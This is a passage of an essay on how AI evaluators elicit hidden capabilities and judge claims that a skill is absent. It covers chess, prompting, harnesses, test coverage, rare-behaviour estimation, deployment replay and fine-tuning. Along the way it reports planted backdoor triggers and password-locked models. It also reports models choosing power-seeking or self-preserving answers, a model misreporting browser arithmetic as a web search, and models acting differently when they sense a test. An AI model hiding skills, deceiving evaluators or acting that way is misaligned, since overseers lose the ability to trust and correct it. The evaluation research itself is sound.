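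The chess ability probably came from the training data. Willison quotes a statement by OpenAI that GPT-4's training data included chess games in PGN, all between players rated 1800 or higher. He thinks this is why no other company's models could play well at the time.

Even people looking for hidden skill underestimated it. The post *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* argued that ChatGPT could play chess if prompted correctly, and put its level at around 1000 Elo. Its author later added a note calling the post out of date, because gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played at 1800 to 2000.

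Chess scores depend heavily on the form of the test. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested more than 50 models, which played by choosing actions within a conversation. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, on its low setting, reached only 758 Elo against engines, and performance varied widely with the format of the conversation and the prompt. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) described each position in a compact code and counted malformed answers as illegal moves. Such answers made up 0.07% of the total for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning but 14.4% for Claude Opus, so part of the measured difference in legal play came from how the models wrote their moves.

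*Game Arena* (2026) rates Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 1325 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 933 in chess played through text. The benchmark uses its own scale, so these ratings don't show that newer models are weaker than the completion model of 2023.

### Would ordinary training hide a skill this well?

Mathematicians designed the models in these theorems to defeat the tester, whereas predictors come from training that isn't designed to do this. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds don't imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. Wu and colleagues expect their result to extend to neural networks. In a narrow sense it clearly does, because a network's units can act as logic gates, so there is a network with a skill hidden in one small block of inputs. This doesn't show that training on human text would ever produce such a network.

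Wu and colleagues also give an example in which a few random tests are enough. A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in some chosen subset of its input are 1. If the subset is empty, the function always outputs 0. Any other parity function outputs 1 on exactly half of all inputs. Suppose a tester knows that the model is a parity function and wants to know whether it ever outputs 1. If it does, each random input has a one-half chance of revealing this, so 20 zeros in a row would occur by chance about once in a million times. Twenty queries are therefore enough for the same 40-bit inputs on which 137 million queries failed earlier, because a parity function's 1s can't be confined to a small part of the input space.

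For trained predictors, we have only a rough expectation about which prompts will bring out a skill. Training develops a skill if it lowers the prediction error on some part of the data, so the prompts that bring it out should mostly resemble text in which it was useful. The chess case fits this expectation, since the completion model played when prompted with game records, which OpenAI is known to have used in training GPT-4. The skill was also not confined to a few exact prompts. *Debunking the Chessboard* found that the model could play whole games legally with either colour and from strange openings. A skill that broad is much easier to find than a block of 2,001 inputs at a random position, if the tester thinks of trying a game record.

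This expectation gives testers a good idea of where to look, but not of how often a skill would appear there. A useful guarantee would be something like "any model from this training process that can plan at all will do so on at least 1% of this set of prompts." Then 299 straight failures on prompts drawn at random from the set would support a claim of absence at the usual 5% standard. Nobody appears to have such a guarantee for large predictors. Wu and colleagues leave open which kinds of structure make certification possible, and Srivastava lists as an open question whether any training method or architecture can provably prevent hidden triggers. The chess results also give some reason for caution, since an odd move history halved the model's performance on the same board.

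The worst case is more realistic if someone may have deliberately planted a trigger. Developers who know exactly what data they used can reasonably consider this unlikely. Developers who trained on text from the open web, where anyone can publish, have less reason to be confident, and an outside evaluator who received the finished model has even less.

A hidden skill may do no harm if nobody can find it. The capability claim is limited to a stated amount of effort, so if finding the right prompt would take 10^60 attempts, the claim is true even though the skill exists. But the people who use a model may reach prompts that its testers didn't. In the 40-bit example, a service that received a billion inputs a day, spread evenly over the whole space, would bring out the hidden skill about twice a day. Users may also know something that the testers don't, such as a format that was common in the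 training data. Within a day of the release of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, people on the internet had found that it could play chess by giving it the moves in standard chess notation.

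## How do weak prompts and tools hide agentic skill?

A capable model can fail even a well-chosen task because the prompt is unclear, or because it lacks space to work through the problem, a second attempt, or a record of what it has already done. Many elicitation methods, which try to bring out a model's best performance, can remove these obstacles without changing its weights.

Gwern (2020), a pseudonymous writer who experimented with OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, reminded other users in July that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Gwern added that the prompt and sampling settings mattered a lot, and that most of the time when GPT-3 had failed, some other combination eventually worked. The maxim resembles Dijkstra's remark about bugs, but Gwern blamed badly chosen prompts and settings rather than too few tests.

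This was one enthusiast's experience, and people who keep changing the prompt until the answer is right are using their own knowledge of the answer. On a yes-or-no question, ten prompts that each produced a random answer would give at least one right answer 99.9% of the time. A prompt found this way is evidence of skill only if it keeps working on new questions.

### What raw output leaves out

A base model may treat a request for a flight as a forum post because nothing in the prompt shows what kind of document it belongs to. Worked examples in the prompt remove much of this uncertainty, which is probably why three examples of valid moves helped so much in the chess experiments. For an agentic task, the example might be a log in which someone gives a command, reads the result and chooses a sensible next command. Examples aren't always the best prompt, though. GPT-3 sorted lists of integers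 well with one style of prompt but did worse when users described the task in plain language or gave it examples.

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so if its first token has to be the answer, all the work must fit into that one step. If it first writes out its reasoning step by step, it can build on the intermediate results. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) prompted models to do this with worked examples that included the reasoning as well as the answer. Its experiments suggested that the method helps most with large models on hard, multi-step tasks where larger models had so far done little better than small ones.

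*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) sorted the 210 tasks of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, by how scores changed with model size. On some tasks, no model beat random guessing. This was especially common for tasks that involved visual reasoning, repeated interaction or several steps. An agent needs most of these skills, so a reader at the time could easily have concluded that language models lacked what agency requires.

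Later that year Suzgun and colleagues put together BIG-Bench Hard, which *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) describes as 23 tasks on which the best models scored far below people. They tested Google's PaLM on them without training it further. One task, Web of Lies, describes a chain of people who each say whether the person before them lies, and asks whether the last one tells the truth. With the usual prompt, PaLM scored about 50% at every size, no better than guessing. With step-by-step prompts, the score rose steadily from about 45% for the smallest version to about 100% for the largest.

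The written-out reasoning in those prompts supplied a method, but the ability to carry it out must have come from the larger model, because the smallest PaLM received the same prompts and still guessed. Developers have since trained their models to reason at length without being asked, but someone testing a bare predictor still has to prompt for it.

A single output can also miss a right answer that repeated sampling would reveal. Suppose a model gives one-word answers and assigns 30% probability to the right word, 40% to one particular wrong word and the rest to others. A tester who always takes the likeliest word will see the wrong answer every time, but ten random draws will include the right word at least once 97% of the time. A commenter in the online discussion *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* reports that some widely shared examples of GPT-3's errors came from always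 taking the likeliest word.

Those ten draws help only if the tester can pick out the good one. A majority vote would usually pick the wrong word here. A few lines of code can check each attempt at a route through a maze, but a program that could reliably choose the best of ten chess moves would itself be a strong chess player, so the result would partly reflect the program's skill. Retrying also requires an environment that the tester can reset, such as a simulation.

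Tools and memory matter more as tasks get longer. A model that can write a program to search a maze, but has nowhere to run it, must carry out the search in its own text, where small errors compound. A language model's only input is its current prompt, so it has no record of its earlier actions except what the scaffold includes there. If the scaffold includes too little, the model has to work out the task again at every step.

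### One model, two scores

The clearest recent example of a memory problem comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, so the games test agentic capability quite directly. When the foundation released them in March 2026, people had solved all 135 games, but every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level, the foundation divides a human baseline for the number of actions by the model's number and squares the result, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%.

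By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, which still puzzled its developers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that they read its attempts and found that the official harness (another word for a scaffold) discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see a record of recent moves with brief notes, but not the plans that had led to them.

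OpenAI turned on one setting that retains the reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Sol also finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

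OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts tests that use general settings open to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

In September ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses on its semi-private games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that Astra chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

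| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At low effort, the same model scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the other. The Standard runs were more expensive at every effort level, so ARC Prize could not have closed the gap just by spending more.

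TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the gap to the harness, and notes that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. This shows how much memory matters, but the adapter contains no knowledge of how to play the games. It gives Astra back what Astra has already worked out. The weaker GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with very similar settings, though on a different set of games, so most of the difference between 38.3% and 99.9% probably comes from the model.

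Some harnesses supply the skill themselves. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, a hand-made harness helped Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 score 97.1% on a familiar game, but the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness's builders had put their own knowledge of the first game into the code. Testing a harness on tasks its builders have never seen is a good way to find out whether a score reflects their skill or the model's.

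A harness with general tools falls in between. One such harness, PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run its own code. In a maze-like game with guards, Astra first wrote a maze solver, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, which is fair, although here the model wrote the most important tools itself. Tools and memory don't guarantee a high score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists 5.2% on the public games for a version of the agent program OpenClaw that had both.

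The Standard harness score of 62.7% is better for comparing models under the same conditions, but 99.9% is the relevant score for the capability claim, since turning on features that OpenAI already offered takes very little effort.

Astra is a trained agent, so the size of its gap may not apply to bare predictors. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, and the Standard harness removed that reasoning, which Astra had learned to use. A predictor without that training might gain less from the same settings. Its testers would also know less about which scaffold suits it.

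Later models show similar gaps. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's December results, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% with an adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best Standard score, 81.2%, but ARC Prize's *Results* page ranks it behind GPT-6.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. That page doesn't name the harness, but its figure for Argon matches the adapter score, so the choice of harness probably also affects which model ranks first.

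### Solving a maze by drawing it

A video predictor can show the steps of a solution in its frames. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* using Veo 3, a video model made by their employer, Google. Without training it for any of the tasks, they gave it a starting image and a written instruction, and it generated an eight-second video. In the maze test, the instruction described a red circle sliding along the white path and stopping on a green circle, and a program checked whether the red circle had crossed a wall.

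Given ten attempts at each 5×5 maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of the mazes, while its predecessor, Veo 2, solved 14%. If the attempts are independent, Veo 3 could reach 78% with an average success rate of only 14% per attempt. Across the measured tasks, scores kept rising up to the tenth attempt without levelling off.

Wording mattered at least as much. In another test, the model had to complete a pattern so that its two halves mirrored each other. The best prompt beat the worst by 40 percentage points on shapes such as hearts and letters, and by 64 points on random patterns. When the researchers asked Veo 3 to mark out the objects in a picture, it did better against a green background than a white one, possibly because so much video uses green screens. The score also depended on which frame was scored, because Veo often kept animating a scene after finishing the task and could spoil the solution.

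Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that their scores are lower bounds on what Veo 3 can do. They apply this even to tasks the model failed outright, such as planning how to move a sofa through a small door. This is a reasonable warning, but it doesn't make it likely that the model has the hidden skill. On visual analogies that involved rotation or reflection, Veo 3 scored below chance, which suggests a consistent error that sampling again from the same prompt would mostly repeat.

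It is less clear that the model plans its way through a maze. Google's service has a language model rewrite each prompt, and that language model probably solved some tasks, including the Sudoku puzzles. For the mazes, the researchers checked that a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably solve them from the image alone.

Selection is a bigger worry, because a model given ten attempts can succeed without foresight. In a maze with four junctions and two choices at each, a model that stayed on the path but guessed at every junction would succeed on 1 attempt in 16 on average, and would have a 48% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. To show planning, Veo 3 would have to do better than such a model on the same mazes, preferably large ones where guessing rarely works.

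A video model draws the maze's walls as well as the route, so it can "solve" a maze by changing the walls. *Reasoning via Video* (2025) scores later models on maze fidelity, which measures how well the video preserves the maze. On mazes with traps, the fast version of Veo 3.1 scored 22.5 out of 100, the pro version scored 82.2, and OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 97.2. The best models now alter the maze much less, but a model can preserve the maze and still draw a wrong route.

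These doubts bear more on how the model finds its route than on whether it has the capability. A program could request ten videos of a maze, discard any in which the circle crosses a wall or the maze changes, and steer a small robot along the route in one of the remaining videos. Together, the program and Veo 3 would get through most 5×5 mazes. An ordinary search algorithm would do this better, but the example shows how a scaffold can turn predicted frames into actions. Someone who had sampled Veo 3 only on typical requests, such as clips of people and animals, would have had no reason to suspect that it could be used this way.

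### When can evaluators stop?

Anyone can blame a failure on the prompt, so evaluators need a way to decide when they have tried hard enough. They can look for a plateau, where further work on elicitation no longer raises the score.

Astra's results show how a plateau can mislead. With the Standard harness, going from low to medium effort added 21 points and from medium to high added 16, but the last two increases in effort added only 4.5 and 3.4. An evaluator who had varied nothing else could reasonably have expected the score to level off in the sixties. PaLM's scores on Web of Lies were also flat across all model sizes until someone changed the prompt.

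A plateau is evidence only about the methods evaluators tried and similar ones. The 3/n bound doesn't cover untried methods, because nobody can sample at random from all possible ways of eliciting a skill. Evaluators can give the model worked examples, room to reason, several attempts, tools and a full record of its actions, instead of rewording one instruction. They can try these separately and then together, since one missing piece can hide the benefit of the others.

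Reading the failed attempts also helps explain why a model failed. OpenAI's developers saw that Sol kept working out each game from the beginning, which suggested that its memory was the problem. If a model had a complete record of a game and still misread the same simple rule every time, its failure would be better evidence of inability. A model may also perform differently if it can tell that it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

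Cost usually forces evaluators to stop before they have tried every prompt and tool they can think of. ARC Prize's twelve Astra runs cost about $360,000 in total and varied only the harness and the reasoning effort on a single benchmark. Running each with every combination of three prompts and three sets of tools would have cost over $3 million.

After a search like this, evaluators can report that they did not bring out the skill with the listed methods and budget. The claim that the model lacks the skill is stronger, because it means that nobody could bring it out with the same effort, even with better ideas. That claim can also become false after the model's release without any change to the weights. People who tested GPT-3 in 2020, for example, had no published guide to step-by-step prompting until 2022.

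## Can broader test coverage support a claim of absence?

Evaluators who have found good prompts and tools still have to choose which tasks to test. Testing more kinds of task helps only if the evaluators have written down the full set of tasks their claim is about. Otherwise nobody can tell how much of that set the tests cover.

Wu and colleagues, who proved the theorem about skills hidden in a block of inputs, define this set precisely. In their framework, a task is a probability distribution over test cases and a rule for scoring the model's output, and a task family is a collection of such tasks. A capability is any summary of the model's scores across the family, such as its average on each task or its lowest average on any task.

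### Six dimensions of agency

For agentic capability, the family varies along at least six dimensions:

- the goal, such as winning a game or fixing a fault;
- the environment, such as a website, a codebase or a maze;
- the tools the scaffold provides;
- the length of the task;
- the context, meaning whatever comes before the task in the prompt, such as the record of a half-finished job;
- the character the prompt asks the model to play, such as an expert engineer or a confused beginner.

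The last two probably matter more for a bare predictor than for a trained assistant, because a predictor continues whatever document it is given, as the chess puzzles with absurd move histories suggest.

With five options per dimension, there are 15,625 combinations. Showing that the model succeeds less than 1% of the time on each of them takes 299 straight failures per combination, or about 4.7 million runs. Evaluators need far fewer runs if the skill depends on only a few settings at once. A well-chosen list of 25 combinations includes every pair of options, and 125 are enough for every triple. The list of 25 will include a case where the model can do the job if all it needs is a terminal and a full record of its actions, but if all six settings have to be right, the list has only a 1 in 625 chance of including the one combination that works. Five goals or five characters are also a small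 sample of those that someone might try.

### Sharing tests between environments

One run can sometimes count as a test of many environments, but not if the environments have nothing in common, because results in one then give no information about the others. Suppose evaluators want to estimate a model's success rate in each of 100 such environments to within 5 percentage points, with at most a 5% chance that any estimate is off by more. Each estimate needs roughly 1/0.05² = 400 runs, so the whole set needs about 40,000, ignoring constant factors. Wu and colleagues prove that no testing strategy can do substantially better in general. The obvious strategy of testing each environment separately takes about 304,000 runs, because it must also allow for an unlucky sample in any one of the 100.

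Overlap reduces these numbers. For example, 100 companies might draw on the same pool of a million office tasks, with each company using its own half of the pool and every task in that half equally likely to come up. Evaluators could draw tasks from the whole pool, then estimate the success rate at one company by ignoring the tasks it doesn't use and doubling the weight of the ones it does. Each run would then count toward the estimates for about 50 companies.

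In general, the evaluators draw test cases from a proposal distribution q and weight each result by p(z)/q(z), the probability of test case z in the environment divided by its probability under the proposal. The following quantity, the χ² divergence, measures how uneven the weights are:

χ²(p‖q) = Σ q(z) (p(z)/q(z) − 1)².

For each company, the weight is 2 on half the pool and 0 on the other half, so the divergence is 1. The χ² radius V of a family is the largest divergence of any of its environments from q, when q is chosen to make that largest value as small as possible. For m environments, an error of ε and a failure probability of δ, Wu and colleagues show that the number of tests needed is at most about

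(1 + V) ln(m/δ) / ε².

With a radius of 1, this gives about 6,000 runs for the 100 companies. This estimate omits constant factors, which can be large in results like this one but add little here. With the constants included, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives about 6,600 runs. Testing each company separately would take about 166,000.

In the formula, the number of runs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of environments. For 10,000 companies with the same overlap, it gives about 9,800 runs, whereas 10,000 environments with nothing in common would need at least about four million.

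This result establishes only the average success rate in each environment, which is a much weaker claim than absence. With an error of 5 points, the evaluators can't distinguish a model that never succeeds from one that succeeds 3% of the time. If all 6,000 runs fail, the zero-success bound puts the success rate below about 0.25% at all 100 companies at once, because about 3,000 of the runs fall in each company's half of the pool. But a model that reliably completes 100 of the million tasks would still have a more than even chance of failing all 6,000 runs, and someone who knew which 100 could use it as an agent for those tasks.

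### Where the overlap runs out

Agentic environments often overlap too little for this to help. A task that needs a browser never comes up in an environment that has only a terminal. Long tasks make the problem worse. Suppose an environment's responses differ slightly from the proposal's, so that 1 + χ² is 1.1 at each step. If the steps are independent, these factors multiply, and after 50 steps their product is about 117. Sampling from the proposal then has no advantage over testing the 100 environments one at a time. Evaluators also have to know how likely each test case is in every environment, and nobody knows this for something like the open web. Wu and colleagues assume full knowledge of the task family and leave other cases to future work.

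The method looks more promising when environments differ in one measurable way. Suppose an agent makes 100 tool calls, each of which fails independently with the same unknown probability, and the evaluators want the agent's success rate for every possible value of that probability. There are infinitely many such environments, but similar failure rates lead to similar results, so a finite grid of failure rates is enough. For families of this kind, Wu and colleagues' bound is about 42,000 runs, ignoring constants, at the same 5% error and failure probability.

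### Forecasting from near misses

A failed run is more informative if evaluators can measure how close it came to success. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a prompt's "elicitation probability", the probability that an output sampled from that prompt shows some behaviour. Two prompts may each fail once even though one elicits the behaviour a third of the time and the other once in a million samples.

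Jones and colleagues base their forecast on a pattern in how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts. Suppose the best prompt in 100 works 0.01% of the time and the best in 1,000 works 1% of the time. The second probability is the square root of the first. If the pattern holds, each further tenfold increase in prompts takes the square root again, so the best prompt in 10,000 should work 10% of the time and the best in 100,000 about 32%. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as record floods, gives some reason to expect this pattern. They fit it to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

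The method was tested mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, the tests used 100,000 generated prompts and computed the probability that the model would give one particular harmful answer. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of these misuse cases. For forecasts about the worst prompt, the share was 72% across all the test set and deployment sizes tested. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. About a third of all the forecasts were too low, and a forecast that is too low could wrongly support a claim of absence.

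Jones and colleagues' experiment on misaligned actions comes closer to testing agency. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, which set up a model's role, and forecast how likely the model would be to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer under the worst of them. The forecasts were off by an average of only 5 percentage points. But each question offered only two answers to choose from, and the researchers caution that the model's choices may not reflect what it would do when it can respond freely.

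### Estimating what nobody has seen

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had earlier tried to estimate probabilities far too small for ordinary sampling. They used tiny language models with one, two or four layers and asked how often a random input would make a given token the model's top choice. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 inputs.

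Their better methods used importance sampling, the same reweighting that lets one test count for many environments. The program searches for inputs that favour the token and samples mostly from those. If an input becomes 1,000 times as common, each success on it counts for a thousandth as much. Another approach fits a distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that activity would reach values that produce the token. It did worse than importance sampling but better than plain sampling.

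Importance sampling has to find at least one input that produces the output in question. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code designed to be impossible to work backwards from. No feasible search will find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

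Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to the same small models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For the rarest tokens, the search-based methods often found no input that produced the token, and returned an estimate of zero. It would be wrong to read these zeros as absence, since every one of these tokens does occur.

The scoring rule Wu and Hilton used penalises an estimate that is ten times too low almost five times as heavily as one that is ten times too high, but it has no finite value for an estimate of zero. They avoided this problem by adjusting each method's estimates using the true answers, which evaluators of a real model wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu's rule gives an estimate of zero a large but finite penalty, and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalise underestimates than overestimates.

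The choice of scoring changes which method does best. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the paper's new method did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, an older method beat it, largely because that method tends to overestimate. Someone who wants to declare a capability absent should use the scoring that penalizes underestimates more and accept some false alarms.

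In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare behaviour from a model's outputs alone. They need a score for how close each output comes to the behaviour, and in their main example the score is the output's length. They gave 1,000 random prompts to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the longest tenth of the responses exceeded 878 tokens. They then varied the prompts that produced those responses, keeping only variants whose responses also exceeded 878 tokens, and the longest tenth of the new responses exceeded 1,719. After another round the threshold was 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the final set exceeded the target of 20,000. Multiplying these proportions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3) gives a probability of about 1 in 3,000 that a random prompt produces a response that long. The procedure took 3,700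 responses, and the same number of ordinary draws would have contained only about one response over 20,000 tokens.

A random procedure assembled the prompts in this experiment from tokens, with the help of a small language model, and they looked nothing like what people write. Using a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. One of NVIDIA's Nemotron models generated more than 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts from one source and 0.9% from another. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a controlled way to compare models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. They also checked the method only against probabilities large enough to confirm by ordinary sampling.

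### Do these methods work for agentic skill?

All of these methods need some graded sign of progress, but an agentic task often shows only success or failure at the end. Jones and colleagues could compute the probability of one fixed harmful answer directly from the model. In an agentic task, many different series of actions can reach the same goal, and the environment responds after each action, so evaluators would have to estimate the success rate by running the agent many times. In a smaller experiment with repeated sampling, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million in total. A large company can afford a million short answers but may not be able to afford a million long agentic runs. Even 100 runs per prompt would often not distinguish a prompt that works 0.5% of the time from one that never works.

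Evaluators can use partial progress as the score instead. AISI counted how many of the 32 steps of its simulated attack each model completed, and a procedure like Eshra and colleagues' could begin each round from the attempts that got furthest. This works only if getting further makes success more likely. A model that can do the first 31 steps but never the last would score almost as high as one that completes the attack. Step counts also produce many ties, which Eshra and colleagues warn can bias their estimates. Wu and Hilton cite two attempts from 2024 to estimate a model's pass rate on capability tests it rarely passes. They acknowledge that their own work on single tokens is unrealistic because the behaviours people worry about probably involve long chains of output or action.

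A bare predictor assigns a probability to any text, so we can easily compute how likely it is to produce the same actions as a person who completed a task. If the environment always responds in the same way, multiplying the probabilities the model gives to the person's actions sets a lower limit on its chance of success, since other routes may also work. A result of 1% would be strong evidence of skill, but a tiny result would be only weak evidence against it, because the model may be more likely to take a different route or use different wording.

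A more basic problem arises when a capability depends on a rare trigger. Suppose a model completes a task 90% of the time on one prompt in 50,000 and almost never on the rest. A test set of 900 prompts has a 98% chance of containing no such prompt. The ten highest elicitation probabilities will then all be close to zero, and so will the forecast based on them, even though a set of 90,000 prompts has an 83% chance of including at least one that works. No curve fitted to the 900 results could predict that jump. Chess was probably a case like this, since a model's response to ordinary prose is a poor guide to how it will respond to a game record.

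Jones and colleagues also assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. They hope past use is often a good enough guide to future use, but they don't test what happens when it isn't.

### Replaying real use

Evaluators can make the test distribution realistic by taking it from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took people's conversations with one of OpenAI's models, removed the final response and had an unreleased model write a new one. They counted how often the new responses showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they compared these forecasts with the model's behaviour in practice. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

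OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, among misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction of change 92% of the time in the categories where a comparison was possible. OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts did so 54% of the time. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, the replays did no better overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's.

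The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the replay system and the live one. With a perfect replay, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Tests of agency may be especially prone to this kind of error, because agency depends on such details far more than chat does.

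Williams and colleagues also tried the method on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so a second language model simulated the tools' responses. When this second model had access to the original session, a copy of the code, and past tool responses, a judge model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the second model lacked that access, the figure was 11.6%.

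*Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a study of customer-service agents at the bank Nubank, shows why such simulations are worth running even when they are less realistic. It reports that the tests caught a setup with no tool-call parser, the code that turns a model's text into tool calls. An evaluator who didn't notice the missing parser could easily have concluded that the model couldn't use tools.

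Developers who want to put a text predictor into a coding tool could replay sessions from an existing coding agent and let the predictor choose the next action. This would be a much better test than 1,000 typical user prompts, because the replayed sessions would have the format used in the tool, and a long record of competent work would make the predictor more likely to continue competently. But a replay that stops after one action would not show whether the model could finish the job.

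Replaying old conversations can't rule out rare skills. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and that it complements but doesn't replace deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Old conversations also don't include tools that hadn't been connected yet. Williams and colleagues say their results aren't evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do or access.

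### A claim that coverage can support

Coverage can support a claim that specifies a rate, a distribution of tasks and an elicitation method. For the 100 companies, the claim might read: "With three worked examples, a terminal and a full record of its actions, the model completes fewer than 0.25% of tasks at each of these companies in a single attempt, at the 5% standard." Someone else could repeat the test and prove the claim wrong.

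The words "at each of these companies" are needed because an average of 0.25% across all 100 would also fit a model that succeeds a quarter of the time at one company and never at the others. "In a single attempt" is needed too, because a user who can recognise a success may try the same task 1,000 times.

The claim doesn't cover a company that uses different tasks or gives the model a browser. To cover such a company, the evaluators have to run new tests or show that the old ones overlap enough with the new conditions that their results can be reweighted.

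## What does further training reveal that sampling does not?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which better prompts, tools and test coverage do not. Evaluators can use it as a test by training the model on examples of a task and measuring how much data or computing power it needs before it succeeds on new cases. If a text predictor has failed at every flight booking but completes most new ones after fine-tuning on 20 worked examples, it probably already had most of the necessary skill, which sampling alone could not have shown.

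The two main training methods are supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of actions that someone has demonstrated, and reinforcement learning, which lets the model make its own attempts and raises the probability of the actions it took in successful ones. If either method produces the capability within a modest training budget, the claim that the model lacks it is false for that budget, whether the training drew out an existing skill or taught a new one.

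### Recovering skills that are known to exist

Evaluators can check how well fine-tuning reveals a skill by trying it on models known to have that skill. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* uses models with deliberately hidden skills to study when fine-tuning is enough to recover them.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared several methods for recovering hidden skills from models. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the skill, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the skill from the most resistant models. Combining methods also helped, and they recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it. The programming result is probably the better guide to agentic capabilities, because a working program, like most agentic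 tasks, takes many correct steps in a row, whereas a multiple-choice answer is a single letter.

Very little training can reveal capabilities that sampling misses. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of the billions in a typical language model, closed up to half of the targeted performance gap. *Bits That Count* finds that when a model already has a skill, a few bits of information, often from a single example, can unlock a large part of its best performance.

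### Did the training draw out the skill or teach it?

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much a model takes from its training examples. Before training on each example, they record the model's surprise at the right answer, in bits. They add up these values and subtract what the finished model would score on the same number of new examples:

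EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n·L.

Here ℓᵢ is the surprise at example i and L is the finished model's average surprise on new examples. EDL stands for excess description length.

Suppose a model starts by guessing on yes-or-no questions, for a loss of 1 bit per question, and after training on 1,000 examples its average loss is 0.1 bits. If the loss drops to 0.1 bits after ten examples, the excess is 0.9 bits on each of those ten, and the EDL is 9 bits. If the loss instead falls steadily over all 1,000 examples, the EDL is about 450 bits. The model's scores before and after training would look the same in both cases.

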